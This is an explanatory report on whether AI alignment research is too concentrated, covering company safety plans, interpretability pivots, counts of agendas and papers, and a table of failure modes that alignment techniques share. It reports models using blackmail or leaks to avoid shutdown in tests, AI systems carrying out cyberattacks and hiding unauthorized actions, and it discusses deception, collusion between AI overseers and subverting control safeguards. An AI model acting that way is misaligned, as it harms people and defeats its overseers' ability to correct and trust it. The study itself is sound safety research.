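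OpenAI also names misuse and misalignment, and adds societal disruption, which includes rising inequality and the danger that authoritarian states pull ahead. The two companies define misalignment differently, so the shared term can make their threat models look more alike than they are. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, and they call this a mistake rather than misalignment. OpenAI counts unintended side effects of an AI system's actions as misalignment, so it would probably classify the same accident that way.

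Google DeepMind bases its approach to misuse on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will appear in frontier models controlled by a few central developers, who can then restrict access to them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such capabilities might instead come from combining several components, each of them easy to copy. An attacker could then rebuild any safeguarded component without the safeguards. The approach also needs every leading developer to take part, since an attacker can switch to the least protected model.

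The companies' methods overlap heavily. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both train models on feedback, use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, monitor models after release, and rely on defense in depth. Shah and colleagues say their approach is most similar to Anthropic's 2023 statement, but with significantly more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. Anthropic's *Alignment* page also describes efforts to develop and implement an ideal persona for its assistant, Claude.

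Some of the overlapping methods rest on opposite assumptions. According to *Shallow review*, iterative alignment, like steering, assumes that deception takes practice. Research on AI control starts from the possibility that a model is already misaligned and actively trying to subvert its safeguards. Google DeepMind pursues both iterative alignment and control, so real diversification can take place inside a single company.

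### What Anthropic would do in a hard world

Unusually, Anthropic's 2023 statement includes a plan in case alignment research fails. Anthropic said nobody knows how difficult alignment will be and described three broad scenarios.

In the easy world, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. Anthropic would then shift its attention to the main dangers, which are misuse and the disruption caused by powerful AI. In the middling world, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic's technical research would make the most difference here. In the hard world, nobody can reliably control systems much more capable than people. Anthropic would then try to prove that safety techniques don't work and warn governments and other institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

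Anthropic accepts that all of its technical bets could fail together, and names a different kind of bet for that case. It is hard to know when to switch, because a model that deceives its developers could make alignment look easy when it is hard, since it would pass the same tests as a well-behaved model. Anthropic recognized this and said it should assume that alignment might be hard until it had enough evidence to rule this out.

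Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judges Anthropic along similar lines in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company looks good to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its methods. If they are much harder than that, Mowshowitz thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. In an earlier post, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of the most important ones. Such critics can accept nearly every step in a company's plan and still expect the plan to fail, so improving the individual techniques does little to answer them.

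### Agendas that need fewer of these assumptions

The nonprofit MIRI, valued in the earlier portfolio arguments for its unusual assumptions, has largely stopped betting on technical research. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI's later *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* disputes both OpenAI's strategy and how the company communicates it.

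The change reduced the variety of technical research, but it may have increased the variety of the wider effort. A campaign to halt the development of superintelligence is most valuable if technical work fails. It relies on governments agreeing on limits and enforcing them. That is a difficult assumption, but it has little to do with whether today's models resemble future ones or whether people can judge superhuman work, and the campaign needs neither to be true.

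LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to have no goals. Its researchers still need a way to train such a system. They also hope to use it as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm. This use depends on a form of the judging assumption, with a machine as the judge.

Safeguarded AI, a program that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024, takes a more mathematical approach. Researchers would write a formal model of the part of the world in which an AI system acts, along with a precise definition of safety. The system would then have to prove that its actions met that definition, so nobody would need to read its reasoning or trust its motives. A computer can check a proof even when the proof is very hard to find, so this agenda relies on the most secure version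 of the claim that judging work is easier than doing it. The doubtful step is writing the model, because a valid proof about an inaccurate model of the world guarantees very little.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund, so it can support agendas with conflicting assumptions. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a contribution to the fund, puts its total at more than £27 million and its typical grants at £50,000 to £1 million per project. Its topics include computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, but work from different disciplines can still share assumptions. Complexity theory, for example, supplied the original theoretical case for debate, which shares RLHF's assumption about judging.

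OpenAI's reason for supporting the fund is very close to the portfolio argument. The company says that progress toward AGI may require breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, and that if today's main methods then stop working, it will be especially important that outsiders have done "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". Shah and colleagues similarly say that agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods are worth investing in, although their own plan concentrates on techniques that fit into current AI development.

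OpenAI and Google DeepMind both favor diversity in the field and concentration in their own main programs. This is a reasonable division of labor. OpenAI points out that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds. Google DeepMind believes powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it wants protections it could put in place quickly. However, the division protects the field only if people outside the companies do the other research at a useful scale.

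Two broader documents are harder to interpret, because a list of research topics shows what its writers consider worth doing but not which assumptions they accept. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement by researchers from many countries, groups research priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. A call for proposals from Open Philanthropy that year listed 21 research areas. Most concerned language models, but the call also invited theoretical work and new ideas for aligning superintelligence.

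### A shared expectation that changed: reverse-engineering neural networks

For several years, many interpretability researchers hoped to understand neural networks completely. In a 2021 paper, researchers at Anthropic compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped that such an understanding could explain existing safety problems and perhaps reveal problems in future models. The hope spread well beyond Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which describes the substantial work that remained, has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MIT and Harvard.

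One obstacle was that individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's activity into a much larger number of features, each ideally representing one concept. Early in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested these tools on practical tasks and published negative results. Sparse autoencoders were worse at spotting harmful requests, for instance, than much simpler classifiers that read the model's activity directly. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

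In December 2025 the team announced a broader pivot, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well, with measurable tests of progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). In the accompanying talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which simple steering of the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

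Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of the mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already uses such tools in some monitors, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

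This could be herding, in which researchers change direction because others have. Two leading teams gave up the same ambition within about a year of each other and ended up with similar priorities. Nanda's talk makes clear that they read each other's work. In a small field, one prominent team's change of mind can persuade others that an approach is not worth pursuing before they have tested it themselves.

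The evidence for learning is stronger. Google DeepMind's team published disappointing results from the tools it had been using months before it announced the pivot. Nanda cited Anthropic for an experimental finding, which is the sort of thing that should change researchers' minds. A field should abandon an approach when tests of it go badly, and if both teams saw the same evidence, we should expect them to move in the same direction.

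Lindsey also cites immediate needs, which are distinct from both herding and learning. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the team worried about relying on written reasoning alone. These are reasons to want practical tools sooner, even if full reverse-engineering were still likely to succeed eventually. Companies that release similar products and face similar incidents will tend to make similar research choices without copying one another.

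In the fall of 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire departed from most of the field by arguing that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), they removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in part of a model and found that the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also reported that most neurons have a single main function, and that automatically written descriptions could predict when a neuron would be active. testingthewaters found the work impressive but noted that nobody outside the big AI companies can tell whether the techniques apply to models whose designs are secret.

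The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the research of Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI before joining Goodfire. If Goodfire is right, part of what failed in 2025 may have been a particular set of tools rather than the ambition, although understanding each neuron would still be far from understanding how billions of them work together.

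The practical turn probably made interpretability a safer bet, since the teams no longer depend on explaining everything. But they all still assume that a concept such as deception leaves a recognizable pattern in a model's internal activity, and that the pattern stays recognizable in situations they did not test. Steering and simple classifiers work only if both assumptions are true.

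## How papers and people are spread across approaches

The companies' plans show their assumptions, but not how much of the field's work depends on each one. Researchers have counted agendas, staff, papers, events and collaborations to estimate where the effort goes. None of these counts measures correlation directly, and they can disagree, because an approach can occupy hundreds of people and produce few papers.

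### Seventy agendas and their staff

Arb Research's 2025 survey gives the most detailed breakdown by agenda. It groups about 800 links to papers and posts under some 70 agendas, or about 80 headings including those for individual companies. The reviewers searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and added papers by about 120 safety researchers and posts from two online forums. A language model filtered the results, and the reviewers sorted them by hand.

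The number of links more than doubled in the year after the 2024 edition, which had about 300, up from about 200 in the 2023 edition. Most of that increase probably came from a more thorough search, because *Methodology*, the reviewers' account of how they worked, puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360.

The reviewers used only public information, and they concede that they mostly captured work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. The survey therefore misses much early-stage thinking and unpublished company research. It also leaves out misuse, policy and security. The reviewers rely on judgment to draw the categories and redraw them each year. They tried grouping the papers automatically, but the results were poor. After publication, a commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups in the survey, reported that a language model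 appeared to have invented the titles listed for the group's three outputs.

Staff appear to be spread across approaches much less evenly than agendas are. The reviewers estimate that over 500 people work full-time on iterative alignment "in some sense", 100 to 200 on reverse-engineering neural networks, 5 to 50 on AI control and at most 10 on Scientist AI. Eight theoretical agendas for which they give figures have 14 to 73 people in total. These are rough guesses, and one person may count toward several agendas, but even the highest figure for theory is less than a sixth of the 500 for iterative alignment.

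Counting only papers makes interpretability look like the larger effort. The survey lists 18 outputs under the two main headings for iterative alignment and 44 for sparse coding, the interpretability work that uses sparse autoencoders. An estimated 50 to 100 people work on sparse coding. Iterative alignment probably has fewer outputs because most people who do it are on company teams that train commercial models, and publishing is not their main job.

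### One list of assumptions for the largest group

The survey's website lists the same assumptions for steering, inoculation prompting, and *Black-box make-AI-solve-it*, the entry on using existing models to improve later ones. The full survey gives this list only once, as a "general theory of change" for iterative alignment as a whole, so the matching entries repeat a single judgment.

That judgment still matters, because it concerns the largest group of staff in the field. According to the list, iterative alignment assumes that:

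- the capabilities that matter are harder to achieve than alignment;
- training does not produce a hidden optimizer inside the model with goals of its own;
- models learn roughly human concepts;
- alignment is a superficial feature of a model, so fairly light training can change it;
- training a model toward what people want also teaches it to avoid what they don't want.

With the others on the list, there are about eleven firm assumptions. If they were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, all eleven would hold only 57% of the time. That is too low an estimate of the chance that iterative alignment will work, because some of the assumptions probably aren't strictly necessary. For example, a team can often train away a visible fault without knowing whether the model's concepts resemble ours. But the calculation shows how a large group could be at risk even if each of its assumptions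 looked safe.

The reviewers also guessed how difficult a situation each agenda is designed for. Of the 62 entries with a guess, 25 target an average case, 19 a pessimistic case and 18 the worst case. By these guesses, the agendas are close to evenly spread, and the field as a whole is not betting on an easy world. Staff are less evenly spread, with about 60% of people working on average-case agendas, compared with 40% of the entries. The staff figure uses the midpoint of each estimate, or the minimum where the reviewers gave only a minimum.

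### The Herfindahl index

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share. The index is 1 if one firm has the whole market and 1/n if n firms have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts how many research agendas could help with each of 13 problems. The problems come from a 2023 list by David Dalrymple, who helped develop the idea of AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees.

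| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training lead to unintended behavior in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Systems with very different goals all seek power and self-preservation | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
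| Systems tend to resist shutdown and correction | 6 |
| The transition to powerful AI should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People cannot bargain as equals with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Humanlike minds and goals are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Preventing catastrophe may require plans too complex to understand | 0 |

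An agenda counts once for every problem it could help with, which makes 128 entries in all. The top three problems have 79 of them, or 62%. The index is

(29/128)² + (26/128)² + (24/128)² + … = 0.151

and the effective number of problems is 1/0.151, or about 6.6. The entries are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over six or seven problems instead of 13. This is a different quantity from the effective number of independent bets, which depends on how likely agendas are to fail together. The effective number of problems says nothing about failure.

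So 6.6 does not show that the field is a monoculture. Agendas that address the same problem can use unrelated methods. The 29 agendas that address misgeneralized goals include filtering harmful text out of training data, tracing a model's behavior back to particular training examples, proving that a system's outputs meet a formal specification, and building a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. A discovery that ruled out one of these approaches would probably not rule out all the others.

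An even spread isn't obviously desirable either. The two problems at the bottom of the table arise when someone tries to end the danger from AI through a decisive step that a powerful AI system plans or carries out. A researcher who thinks nobody should attempt this has little reason to work on them. The zero may also partly reflect how papers were labeled. Debate is meant to help people judge work they couldn't check alone, which seems relevant to plans too complex to understand.

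The labels are the reviewers' "best guess", and the result depends on how finely Dalrymple divided the problems. For example, combining the two problems about deceiving and hacking supervisors would lower the effective number to 5.2, even if no researcher changed what they do. The tally also gives an agenda with three people the same weight as one with 500.

The index can also overstate a field's diversity. Agendas spread evenly over all 13 problems would have an effective number of 13 even if every agenda depended on the same claim about language models. This is because the index treats any two categories as completely different, while some other measures account for how similar they are.

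### From philosophy to experiments

A history of the field posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026 lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including new organizations, publications and grants. Foundations and strategy, a category that covers agent foundations and philosophical work on global risks, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, when technical safety work made up about 60%.

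The author warns that the number of events in a period reflects how thoroughly they searched it more than how much happened, and that they covered recent years in far more detail. The early period has just nine events, so 67% is six events. The latest has 82, excluding grants and other payments, so 6% is about five. On these numbers, foundational work stayed small while everything else grew, so its share fell.

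For the portfolio argument, the number of people working on an unusual agenda matters more than their share of the field, because the agenda's chance of success depends on having enough people to make progress. Five researchers on a neglected theory are no less likely to succeed because a thousand others have taken up interpretability. However, foundational work has also lost some capacity, since MIRI, the best-known organization doing it, turned away from technical research in 2024.

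The same history lists 24 new organizations in 2024, more than in any other year. Many had a narrow focus. Goodfire, Transluce and Simplex worked on interpretability, Palisade Research and Gray Swan on security and evaluations, and Geodesic on monitoring chains of thought. A field can gain organizations this way without gaining many new ideas about what makes AI safe. If models' internals are too hard to understand, interpretability will fail no matter how many companies work on it.

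New organizations can still add some diversity within a subject. In the fall of 2026, for example, Goodfire argued that neurons are easier to understand than most interpretability researchers had assumed. A few newcomers have also moved further from the mainstream, such as LawZero, with Scientist AI, and Softmax, which studies alignment among multiple AI systems. The kinds of organization involved have become more varied too. Researchers accounted for 56% of events in the first period but only 29% in 2024–2026, when companies accounted for 26% and government bodies for 24%. How far this protects the field depends on whether newcomers choose different problems or join existing lines of work.

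The measured concentration of alignment research depends heavily on whether RLHF papers count as safety papers. The author's keyword searches found 25 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, as the technique became a standard way to train commercial models. A separate search for safety papers, which counted each paper once, found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. Excluding RLHF papers as ordinary machine learning would hide how heavily the industry relies on the method, but including them would add many papers that aim simply to make chatbots more useful.

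### What the companies published, and what they left out

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wrote *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They found 80 relevant papers by the three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from January 2022 to July 2024. They put each paper in the best-fitting of 11 categories. Improving human feedback had 31 papers, interpretability 19, robustness (making systems reliable in unfamiliar situations and under attack) 10 and safety evaluations 9. The other seven categories had 11 papers in total, and two of those categories had none.

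These figures give an effective number of 4.2 categories out of 11. Comparing this with the 6.6 problems above would mean little, because the two lists divide the field differently. The biggest category includes RLHF, RLAIF, debate and iterated amplification. At least RLHF and debate rely on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Many papers in this category therefore share this important assumption, so their concentration is a warning of correlated failure.

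Delaney and colleagues knew that companies keep some of their research private, for example because publishing work on robustness could help attackers. So they also considered three incentives companies might have to pursue each kind of research: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products. RLHF does well on all three, since it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. Debate falls in the same category but is much further from use, so the researchers expected companies to favor the more mature methods.

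They expected three neglected categories to stay unattractive to companies:

- Model organisms of misalignment, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem. This work could alarm the public. It could also increase a company's legal liability, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it knew how its products could be unsafe.
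- Multi-agent safety, which concerns harm from interactions between AI systems. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it.
- Safety by design, which includes agent foundations and systems with mathematical guarantees. It is slow, speculative and unlikely to improve current products.

The forecast for model organisms was too pessimistic, although Delaney and colleagues had named Anthropic as a possible exception because its researchers pioneered this kind of work. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models in which models used blackmail or leaked information to avoid being shut down. Researchers have also found that training a model on one narrow harmful task can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, and the Arb survey lists 17 outputs on this effect.

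Multi-agent safety has grown, though mostly outside the companies. The 2025 survey gave it a new section with six agendas and 62 outputs, but estimated that only about 40 to 65 people work on them. Google DeepMind funds some of this research. The original count of zero was partly due to the search rules, which only included papers that had a first author at one of the three companies or appeared on a company's website. Those rules excluded some of DeepMind's work on cooperation between AI systems, including a set of tests called Melting Pot.

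Safety by design has received most of its support from governments and nonprofits, much as Delaney and colleagues expected. ARIA had already committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI program when they wrote. The 2025 survey estimates that 10 to 100 people work on systems with safety guarantees and up to 10 on Scientist AI.

The other empty category in 2024 was AI control, which companies have since taken up, as Delaney and colleagues thought they might if outsiders first showed that it was promising. The 2025 survey lists 22 outputs on control and names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organizations involved, along with the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. An approach that companies ignore may therefore need only a small group to develop it until companies can see its value. That is a reason to fund outsiders early, but it may work only for approaches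 that fit the way companies already build AI.

### Companies and universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies produced 383 of the safety and reliability papers, and the universities produced 795. The study added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies in the earlier count, and it included research on AI products already in use.

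The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models, mostly before release. Work on bias and ethics came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on areas where deployed AI could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with any of these. Six company papers and 16 university papers were about effects on people's behavior, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

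The percentages make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because they are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The keywords were also narrow. The medical ones covered hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so the search could miss a paper on diagnosing cancer. Strauss and colleagues found that company research had far more influence than university research, but their citation data left out the main version of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have made the companies' lead look even larger.

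Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives priority to catastrophic risks from future AI. Even people who accept that philosophy and find the companies' priorities sensible should worry about a shared threat model. Most of the companies' safety research focuses on dangers in the model itself. If serious harm came instead from the products that other firms build around a model, or from how people behave after months of using one, much of that research could miss it at once. Universities cannot easily fill the gap, because the companies hold most of the data on how people use their systems.

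### Ties between safety and ethics researchers

Strauss and colleagues noticed surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied a different division, between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers. Their definition of safety research includes alignment, robustness and catastrophic risk, while ethics research covers fairness, accountability and the harm AI systems already do.

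One study of AI safety and ethics research started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. It then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with just one paper. Of these links, 83.1% were between two people in the same camp, safety or ethics. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would have been about half.

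The division may be less sharp than this suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stayed within their camp. Those percentages produce the overall figure of 83.1% only if every tie joins two people who each belong to one camp. The calculation therefore seems to leave out the mixed authors or assign them to a camp, even though they are the most likely to connect the two.

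Roytburg and Miller argue that the connection between the camps is fragile because it depends on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the camp labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of such paths. Most of this dependence therefore arises because a few authors have very many collaborators, as is common in science, and not because of the division between the camps. Their evidence that the camps are far apart is stronger. A chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connects 16.9% of pairs with one person from each camp, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

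Two groups that rarely work together are less likely to pick up each other's mistakes, although they may also be slower to learn from each other's discoveries. Co-authorship shows only who works together, and people who never do so can still share assumptions. Roytburg and Miller also treat safety as a single camp, so their study cannot show whether researchers in interpretability, RLHF and agent foundations form separate groups or one closely connected community. Finding out would require a similar map of the safety camp alone that includes the preprints and company reports they left out, since much alignment research never appears at a conference.

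## Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Defense in depth, the layering of protections in one AI system, depends on those protections not failing together. Counts of papers, staff and co-authors don't measure this, because they describe research programs rather than finished safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls defense in depth a core principle of risk management. It describes systems that combine a safety-trained model with input and output filters and other monitors, but notes that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate.

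### Why layers need to fail separately

Defense in depth began as a military idea, and the nuclear industry has made it a formal requirement. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks for consecutive levels of protection that would all have to fail before people or the environment were harmed. The agency considers the "independent effectiveness" of these levels a necessary part of the concept.

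Dung and Mai show why it matters whether safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together one time in ten, which is worse than a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred.

Even a rare shared cause of failure can take away most of the benefit of using several layers. Suppose some condition defeats all ten layers in one case out of a hundred. The risk that all ten fail is then at least one in a hundred, even if they fail independently in every other case.

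The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had a shared cause of this kind. The reactors shut down as intended when the earthquake struck, but the plant lost all six of its outside power lines. The tsunami then disabled nearly all the electrical systems and all but one of the on-site emergency AC power supplies, and cut the plant off from the heat sink it needed for cooling. In *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), the Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that defense in depth was still valid, but that regulators should pay more attention to events that can defeat several levels of defense at once.

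Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to improve reliability by having several teams write the same program separately. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in a 1986 experiment. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the programs failed at the same time significantly more often than independence would predict. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way.

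AI models also make correlated errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Extra layers can therefore still help when they are not fully independent. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models that resemble it. Both findings are a problem for alignment techniques in which one AI system supervises another.

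### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai examined which alignment techniques share failure modes, and knew of no earlier study of the question. Their paper, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in conference proceedings in July 2026, covers seven techniques: RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization, debate, representation engineering, Scientist AI and iterated amplification.

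Some failure modes threaten only one family of techniques. Debate, for example, fails if people are as easy to persuade of falsehoods as of truths. Dung and Mai set these aside and look at seven more general conditions that could defeat many techniques at once:

- Safety tax. Making a system safe has a cost, often in performance, that developers can't or won't pay. The world could avoid catastrophe by building only AI as weak as that of 2010, but few developers would agree to it.
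- Capability jumps. AI systems become extremely capable, or improve very fast or in sudden leaps.
- Early deception. Early in training, models develop a strong tendency to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Collusion. AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
- Emergent misalignment. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
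- Hard evaluation. Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Bad generalization. A model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means the technique is prone to the failure mode, and a question mark means Dung and Mai consider the answer unclear.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
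|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

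RLHF and RLAIF differ only in their vulnerability to collusion. In RLHF, the feedback comes directly from people, so there is no AI evaluator for the model to collude with, and there are usually too many raters for a few to have much influence.

Four techniques are vulnerable to jumps in capability. RLHF fails once a model's work is too advanced for human raters to assess. RLAIF might avoid this problem, but Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that it works when the evaluator is much weaker than the model in training. A big enough leap from one generation of models to the next could therefore break it. The same leap could break weak-to-strong generalization, because each generation helps to supervise the next. Debate could fail if the AI systems were far more capable than their human judge. Dung and Mai point out that gorillas could not judge a debate between humans, whatever its format.

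Iterated amplification avoids this failure mode because a person breaks down every task and so controls which skills the AI system learns. Relying on a person also makes the method expensive and probably limits how capable the system can become, since some tasks may be too complicated for a person to break down.

Representation engineering does well on emergent misalignment. Researchers have traced that problem to patterns of internal activity associated with "evil" personas, which a model picks up during pretraining. Developers could look for these patterns and suppress them. But they would be applying the technique after the model has acquired its capabilities, so a model that had already learned to deceive might be able to trick it. Training a model against such a tool could also teach the model to deceive more skillfully, which is why the last column is marked "yes".

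If Scientist AI really has no goals, it is safe from early deception because it has no reason to deceive anyone. Dung and Mai are less sure that it would be safe at very high capabilities. Goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people or be misused even if it had no goals.

### Three groups and what to fund

Dung and Mai sort the techniques into three groups. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization require few resources and share almost all their failure modes, largely because they all fit into the standard way of training language models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification require many more resources but mostly avoid those failure modes. Debate and representation engineering, the third group, require a moderate amount of resources and have weaknesses that largely complement each other. Dung and Mai conclude that relying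 only on the first group is very risky, and that developers should be more cautious about building and releasing dangerous systems if their safeguards turn out to be highly correlated.

They recommend public funding for the expensive techniques because a company that adopted one could fall behind its competitors, while a publicly funded project would face less competitive pressure. They prefer Scientist AI to iterated amplification because Scientist AI doesn't need people to break down every task and has no obvious performance ceiling. They also see a role for political action in making developers more willing to pay for safety and in influencing how fast AI advances.

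The main recommendation for AI companies is to find out whether debate and representation engineering can work together. They already have the models and infrastructure to do this. The research would have to show whether debate works in practice at all, and whether adding a small amount of debate training to the usual process could stop deception from developing early.

Dung and Mai also call for more research on how alignment training generalizes, because every technique except Scientist AI could fail if it generalizes badly. No failure mode in the table threatens all seven techniques, but Dung and Mai expect companies to reject Scientist AI because of its high safety tax. Bad generalization alone could therefore defeat every technique that companies are likely to use, which is a further reason to study it.

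### How much each pair overlaps

One way to measure the overlap between two techniques is to divide the number of failure modes they share by the number that at least one of them has. The result is 0 if they share none and 1 if their failure modes are identical. RLHF has five failure modes, and RLAIF has the same five plus collusion, so their overlap is 5/6, or 0.83. Debate and representation engineering have six between them but share only bad generalization, so their overlap is 1/6, or 0.17. These scores count unclear entries as "no".

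| | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 0.83 | | | | | |
| Weak-to-strong | 0.83 | 1.00 | | | | |
| Debate | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | | | |
| Representation engineering | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | | |
| Scientist AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Iterated amplification | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Debate's failure modes overlap much more with those of the cheap techniques than with those of representation engineering, the other technique in the middle group. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and debate all depend on someone or something judging a model's work. The six pairs among these four have an average overlap of 0.83, while the other 15 pairs average 0.18. Judged by failure modes alone, the seven techniques look like one cluster of four, with three techniques outside it.

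The overlap of 0.50 between Scientist AI and iterated amplification differs from the other high scores because it comes only from their high safety tax, which affects whether developers adopt the techniques rather than whether the techniques would provide safety. A funder who backed both would be well protected against technical surprises but poorly protected against companies rejecting both because of the tax.

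Among the five techniques without a clear cost problem, debate and representation engineering have the lowest overlap, which supports the recommendation to combine them. However, debate is a better partner for representation engineering than RLAIF is only because its entry for early deception is "no". If that entry were "yes", debate would have the same failure modes as RLAIF, and its overlap with representation engineering would be 0.33.

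That "no" is questionable. Dung and Mai base it on mathematical results in which honest debaters win, and say that successful debate can expose a deceptive model. But they also think a sufficiently good feedback process might prevent deception in weak-to-strong generalization, and they still give that technique a "yes". A deceptive debater could also win if evaluation is too hard for the judge, so debate is fully safe from deception only when another of its failure modes is absent.

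### How far to trust the scores

Every entry is the judgment of two researchers, who call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries conflict with the researchers' own explanations, and these conflicts remain in the version published in 2026.

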